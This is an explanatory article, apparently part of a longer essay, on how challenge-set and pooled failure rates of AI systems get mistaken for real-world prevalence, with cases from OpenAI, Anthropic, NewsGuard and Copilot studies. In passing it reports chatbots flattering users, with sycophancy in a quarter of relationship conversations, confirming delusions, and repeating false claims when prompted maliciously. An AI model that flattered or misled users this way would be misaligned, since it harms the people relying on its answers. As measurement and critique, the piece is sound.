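Williams and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefits of a challenge set while still estimating the overall rate. Future simulations could oversample conversations in which misbehavior is likely, then correct for the resulting bias, much as Pinterest does when it samples by risk score.

For example, suppose a misbehavior occurs once in a million replies, and a classifier can identify the riskiest 1% of conversations, which produce 90% of the cases. A uniform sample of a million replies would contain one case on average, and more than a third of these samples would contain none. If the evaluator has at least 50 million conversations to choose from, half of the sample can come from the risky 1%, which would raise the expected number of cases to about 45. Weighting each risky reply by 0.02 and every other reply by 1.98 would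 usually give an estimate of about 0.9 per million, slightly below the true rate because the low-risk half would rarely contain a case.

This would give the developer many more failures to study, but it wouldn't prove that the misbehavior is rare. Finding no cases among 500,000 low-risk replies is still compatible with a rate of almost six cases per million replies in overall traffic. Williams and colleagues also warn that old conversations may not elicit misbehavior that depends on a model's new abilities. If no logged conversation gives the model a chance to misuse a new tool, the sample can't include that misuse, and reweighting can't correct for its absence.

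## Reports that mistake one rate for the other, and what it costs

People misread failure rates in three main ways. For the invented product, the mistakes would look like this:

- They take a pooled rate or a challenge-set rate for the prevalence: "The model fails 13.1% of the time."
- They take one category's rate for the overall rate: "The model fails 40% of the time."
- They use a low prevalence to dismiss a high category rate: "Only 0.04% of replies give dangerous help with weapons, so weapons aren't a problem." The 0.04% is correct, but the model fails on 40% of weapons requests.

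News coverage often turns a test result into a prevalence, and sometimes the organization that ran the test does so in its own headline.

### Signs of psychosis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both a prevalence estimate and a challenge-set result. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations. An automatic grader scored the August version as following OpenAI's guidelines in 27% of them and the October version in 92%.

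Multiplying the two results can give the wrong rate of bad replies, because the 8% failure rate comes from a challenge set. OpenAI built that set around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If 0.01% of messages show such signs and the model fails on 8% of them, then 8 messages in a million get a bad reply. But suppose one in ten real conversations of this kind is as hard as those in the test, and the model fails on 8% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. The failure rate for the whole category is then 1.7%, and 1.7 messages in a million get a bad reply.

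The units don't match either, because the 0.01% is a share of messages and the 8% is a share of test conversations. Someone who describes a delusion in one message may send twenty more that show no obvious sign of it, and the calculation would leave out any bad replies to those twenty.

Both numbers are also uncertain. The 0.01% includes some false alarms, which OpenAI accepts so that it can detect more real cases. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a grader with a slightly different standard could report a failure rate well above or below 8%.

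OpenAI also estimates how much the update reduced bad responses in real traffic, but doesn't publish the rates before and after. Readers can still compare the reductions with those on the tests.

| Area | Failure rate on the test, August to October | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
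| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests showed a larger improvement than real traffic did in two of the three areas, perhaps because they contained so many of the old model's known failures. (The comparison is rough, because other new safeguards also contributed to the real-traffic figure for self-harm.)

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, and repeats this in the GPT-5.5 card. Readers didn't always see the warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance on "psychosis-related prompts" rose from 27% to 92%, but doesn't mention that OpenAI had picked difficult prompts.

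heise online's *ChatGPT*, an article translated from German with technical assistance, goes further. It reports that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and then applies the 27% and 92% to "these conversations". ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, so about 560,000 of them show such signs. A reader could conclude that ChatGPT had been responding badly to 73% of these people, or about 400,000 a week, but OpenAI's data don't support any such number.

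heise online also reasons that if bad responses fell by 65% to 80%, more than 20% of responses must still be bad. What remains is 20% to 35% of the *previous failures*. If 5% of responses had been bad before the update, between 1% and 1.75% would be bad after it.

### One topic's rate applied to every conversation

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Analyzed 1M Claude Chats* applies the 25% to all guidance conversations. For the 37,657 in the study, that would mean about 9,400 sycophantic conversations instead of about 3,400. The website's headline reads as if 25% of the million chats had been sycophantic, but Anthropic graded sycophancy only in the guidance conversations.

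The website then warns readers that if they ask Claude whether to quit their job, there is roughly a one in four chance that it will flatter them. The published figures imply a lower rate. Relationships and spirituality together account for about half of the 9% overall rate, which leaves about 4.5 percentage points for all other topics. Career questions are 26% of guidance conversations, so even if all the remaining sycophantic conversations were about careers, the rate for careers would be only about 17%. It is probably closer to 5%, the average for the seven domains other than relationships and spirituality.

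Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* makes a smaller mistake, comparing 25% for relationships with 9% "across other verticals". The 9% includes the relationship conversations. The rate for the other 88% of conversations is (9% − 3%) / 88%, or about 7%, so the article understates how much worse Claude did on relationships.

It would be just as wrong to reassure someone asking about their marriage that Claude is sycophantic only 9% of the time. The 25% rate for relationship conversations is a much better guide for that person, even though only 12% of guidance conversations are about relationships.

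### Audits with as many malicious prompts as neutral ones

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard writes three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt intended to generate misinformation. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, ten of each type.

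NewsGuard's sample has three categories of equal size, and its headline figures are rates pooled across them. The prompts are also a challenge set, because each one concerns a claim that NewsGuard already knew to be false.

*Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) gives NewsGuard's results by prompt type for ten false claims about the war in Iran. NewsGuard doesn't publish an estimate of how common each type of prompt is, so the last column of the table is an invented mix of users.

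| Type of prompt | False claims repeated in English | False claims repeated in French | Share of prompts in the audit | Share in an invented mix of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 33.3% | 90% |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 33.3% | 8% |
| Malicious | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 33.3% | 2% |
| **Total** | **15 of 30 (50%)** | **17 of 30 (57%)** | | |

With the invented mix, Le Chat would repeat the false claim in 15% of its English replies instead of 50%. That 15% would apply only to prompts about these false claims. If 5% of all news questions were about claims like these, they would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate of false answers about the news, and the audit has no data on the other 95% of questions. The category rates are also very uncertain, since one failure in ten neutral prompts is compatible with a rate from 0.3% to 45%.

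Some critics consider the leading and malicious prompts misleading. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that some real users have agendas and that propagandists already use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. Those are good reasons to test such prompts, and the 80% rate for malicious ones is important evidence about Le Chat's safeguards. But those reasons don't justify treating malicious prompts as a third of all use.

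NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of ten chatbots attracted more attention. NewsGuard (2025) announced it with the headline that AI models "Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time". In the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, Desmarais (2025) restated this as "1 in 3 AI answers are false". The article explains the three types of prompts only in its last section, so a reader who stops earlier will think that the 35% applies to ordinary answers.

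Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) is more careful. Before giving the percentages, it explains that the prompts came from a catalog of false claims and that some were written to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* is better still, because it reports the 10%, 60% and 80% along with the pooled 50% and mentions leading prompts in its headline.

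### Vulnerable code from scenarios chosen for risk

An older example is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a study of GitHub Copilot in its first months. Copilot suggests code as programmers type, and Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had it complete 89 short programs. They based most of these on a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, writing three scenarios for each of the 18 that suited the experiment and collecting up to 25 completions of each scenario. They designed every scenario so that a naive solution could contain the weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

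The 40% combines three experiments:

| Experiment | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common software weaknesses | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one database task | 17 | 407 | 38% |
| 6 hardware weaknesses | 18 | 198 | 28% |

Nearly a quarter of the programs are variations on a single task. Within the main experiment, some scenarios produced no vulnerable programs and others produced only vulnerable ones, so a different choice of scenarios could have given a very different total. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are artificial and don't fully reflect real software. But they also describe the study as an investigation of the "prevalence" of insecure suggestions, which encourages readers to treat the 40% as a prevalence estimate.

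NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time* (2021) presents the rate in its own researchers' test scenarios as Copilot's general rate, and doesn't mention that the researchers chose those scenarios for their risk. *AI can write code like humans*, from NYU's engineering school, Tandon, limits the result to "certain tasks where security is crucial". Communications of the ACM's *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear* calls the scenarios "typical programming tasks" but ends by warning that they are synthetic and that the rate in practice might differ.

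If one in ten of Copilot's suggestions had been for code where such a weakness was possible, and 40% of those were vulnerable, 4% of all its suggestions would have had one of these weaknesses. The true figure could have been higher, because Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and many of the programs had others.

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) used Copilot's code from actual projects to get closer to the real frequency. This avoids artificial scenarios but leaves out suggestions that developers rejected.

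The same misreading is still common. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 language models introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of cases across 80 tasks that Veracode selected. The tasks gave the models a choice between a secure and an insecure method, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's headline nevertheless refers to "Nearly Half of All Development Tasks", and TechRadar's *Nearly half of all code generated by AI* extends the result to all AI-written code.

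Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models failed 44% of the company's test tasks. Veracode, which sells security tools, also says that AI writes about half of all committed code in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools, and claims that "the same failure rate now applies to much more code". However, the failure rate depends heavily on which weakness a task tests. Models failed 13% of the tasks about cryptography and 88% of those about log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records. An organization's real rate depends on how often its code involves each of these situations, so multiplying 44% by AI's share of the code doesn't establish that 22% of its new code is vulnerable.

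### A better score with more failures

These mistakes can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose the developer of the invented product is considering replacing its model with one that fails on 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% of replies in the four categories.

| Category | Replies in the month | Failures, current model | Failures, rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 900,000 | 4,500 (0.5%) | 9,000 (1%) |
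| B: health | 80,000 | 1,600 (2%) | 1,600 (2%) |
| C: legal and financial advice | 19,000 | 1,900 (10%) | 950 (5%) |
| D: weapons | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| **All replies** | **1,000,000** | **8,400 (0.84%)** | **11,750 (1.2%)** |
| **Pooled rate, equal-size sample** | | **13.1%** | **7.0%** |

Switching to the rival would add 3,350 failures a month, an increase of 40%, even though its pooled failure rate is just over half the current model's. The rival does better in the two rarest categories and worse in the most common one.

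A significance test would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 400 replies per category, the gap between the pooled rates is 6.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. Reweighting the same samples gives a gap of 0.34 points in the other direction, with a margin of about 1.1 points, so the samples are too small to show which model fails less often overall. The developer would need thousands more everyday replies from each model to find out.

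The developer might still prefer the rival because failures about weapons are more serious. If failures in the other three categories are as bad as each other, the rival does less harm overall only if a weapons failure is at least 18 times as bad as one of those, and many people would accept that it is.

### Trends that don't come from the model

The pooled rate can also change when the model stays the same. Suppose the evaluator of the invented product starts to track self-harm as a fifth category. The month includes 1,000 self-harm replies, which used to count as everyday requests, and 600 of them fail. The pooled rate rises from 13.1% to 22.5%, while the overall failure rate stays at 0.84%. Someone comparing the two reports would think the model had become much less safe. If the evaluator instead dropped the weapons category from the original four, the pooled rate would fall to 4.2%, and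 the model would seem to have improved by two thirds.

SORRY-Bench removed a category in which most models complied with most requests, which lowered those models' average compliance rate even though their behavior hadn't changed.

A trend can also depend on which responses count as failures. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

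| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Didn't answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of all answers | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated more false claims and also corrected more of them. NewsGuard's press release has "average fail rate doubles" in its subheading, but the release also describes a broader fail rate that includes refusals, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the rate of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the rise from 18% to 35% across all prompts. NewsGuard has a good reason to emphasize false answers, since refusing to answer is arguably better than repeating propaganda, but a reader needs all three rows to understand what happened.

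The test also changes, because NewsGuard uses claims that are spreading at the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a figure slightly above 28% for January 2026. That is lower than August's 35%, but NewsGuard used a different set of ten claims and added an eleventh chatbot, so the chatbots it tested in August haven't necessarily improved.

Changes in who provides the data can have the same effect. In another study, Anthropic looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against them. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't determine why. One possible explanation it lists is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send in fewer conversations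 about those.

Suppose users submit 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about basic mistakes and 20 are potentially disempowering. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the 20 potentially disempowering conversations rise from 2.0% of the sample to 2.7%. That looks like an increase of a third, although users are having no more of these conversations than before.

### False reassurance

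A pooled rate can make a product look safer than it is. Suppose 90% of a tax assistant's replies are about tax and 10% of those fail, while the rest fall into three rare categories that each fail 0.5% of the time. In a sample with equal numbers of replies from each category, the pooled rate is 2.9%, but about 9% of all the assistant's replies fail. In a month with a million replies, someone using the pooled rate would expect about 29,000 failures when there are more than 90,000. A company that had decided to release the assistant only if its failure rate was below 5% would release it if it relied on the pooled rate.

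A correct overall prevalence can also falsely reassure readers if they take it for the rate within a particular topic. In its study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as confirming a user's delusion, in about one conversation in 1,300. Potentially disempowering conversations of all kinds made up about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but almost none of those about software development, the most common topic. The overall rate is low partly because so many conversations are about that topic.

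(Those topic rates can't be combined into an overall rate by weighting them with the topic shares. The shares of the five largest topics alone add up to about 135%, so some conversations must count under more than one topic.)

A low rate can also mean a large number of people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If the model responded badly to a hypothetical 1% of them, it would fail 12,000 people every week, so even a low failure rate in a rare category may be too high.

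The 1.2 million is easy to misread too:

- It counts people who show signs of suicidal planning, not bad replies or people whom ChatGPT has harmed.
- It counts users, not conversations. heise online describes the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations. If the average user had ten conversations a week, 0.15% of conversations would be 12 million.
- It is no more certain than the 0.15%. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.
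- It can't simply be added to the counts for other risks. OpenAI gives 0.07% of users for psychosis or mania and another 0.15% for emotional reliance, but some users show signs of more than one. The number of people with any of these signs is somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million.

### What a report should state

Most of these mistakes would be harder to make if the original report put five things close to the number itself:

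- **The population and the unit.** A rate per message, per conversation and per user can differ several times over, as OpenAI's 0.01% and 0.07% do.
- **How the evaluator selected the prompts.** "Challenging" is an easy word for a journalist to cut. It would be clearer to state that the evaluator picked conversations on which earlier models had failed.
- **The number of outputs graded in each category, and how many failed.** Readers can then see that Le Chat's 10% on neutral prompts is one response out of ten.
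- **The weights behind any total, or a statement that there are none.** Veracode gives an average pass rate of 56% across the models it tested, but 51% for models specialized in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the average over all models can't be 56%. The company may have weighted the results or used different sets of models, but its summary doesn't explain which.
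- **Whether readers may take the total as a prevalence.** If they may not, the report should give the reason in the same sentence as the total.

For the invented product, a bad sentence would be:

> The model fails on 13.1% of requests.

A good sentence for the same result would be:

> In random samples of 400 replies per topic from one month's traffic, the failure rate was 0.5% for everyday replies, 2% for health, 10% for legal and financial, and 40% for weapons. Weighting these rates by each topic's share of traffic gives an estimated failure rate of 0.84% for all replies (95% interval: 0.2% to 1.5%).

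An evaluator who doesn't know the topic shares can keep the first half of that sentence and replace the rest with "we don't know how common these topics are, so we can't estimate an overall failure rate".
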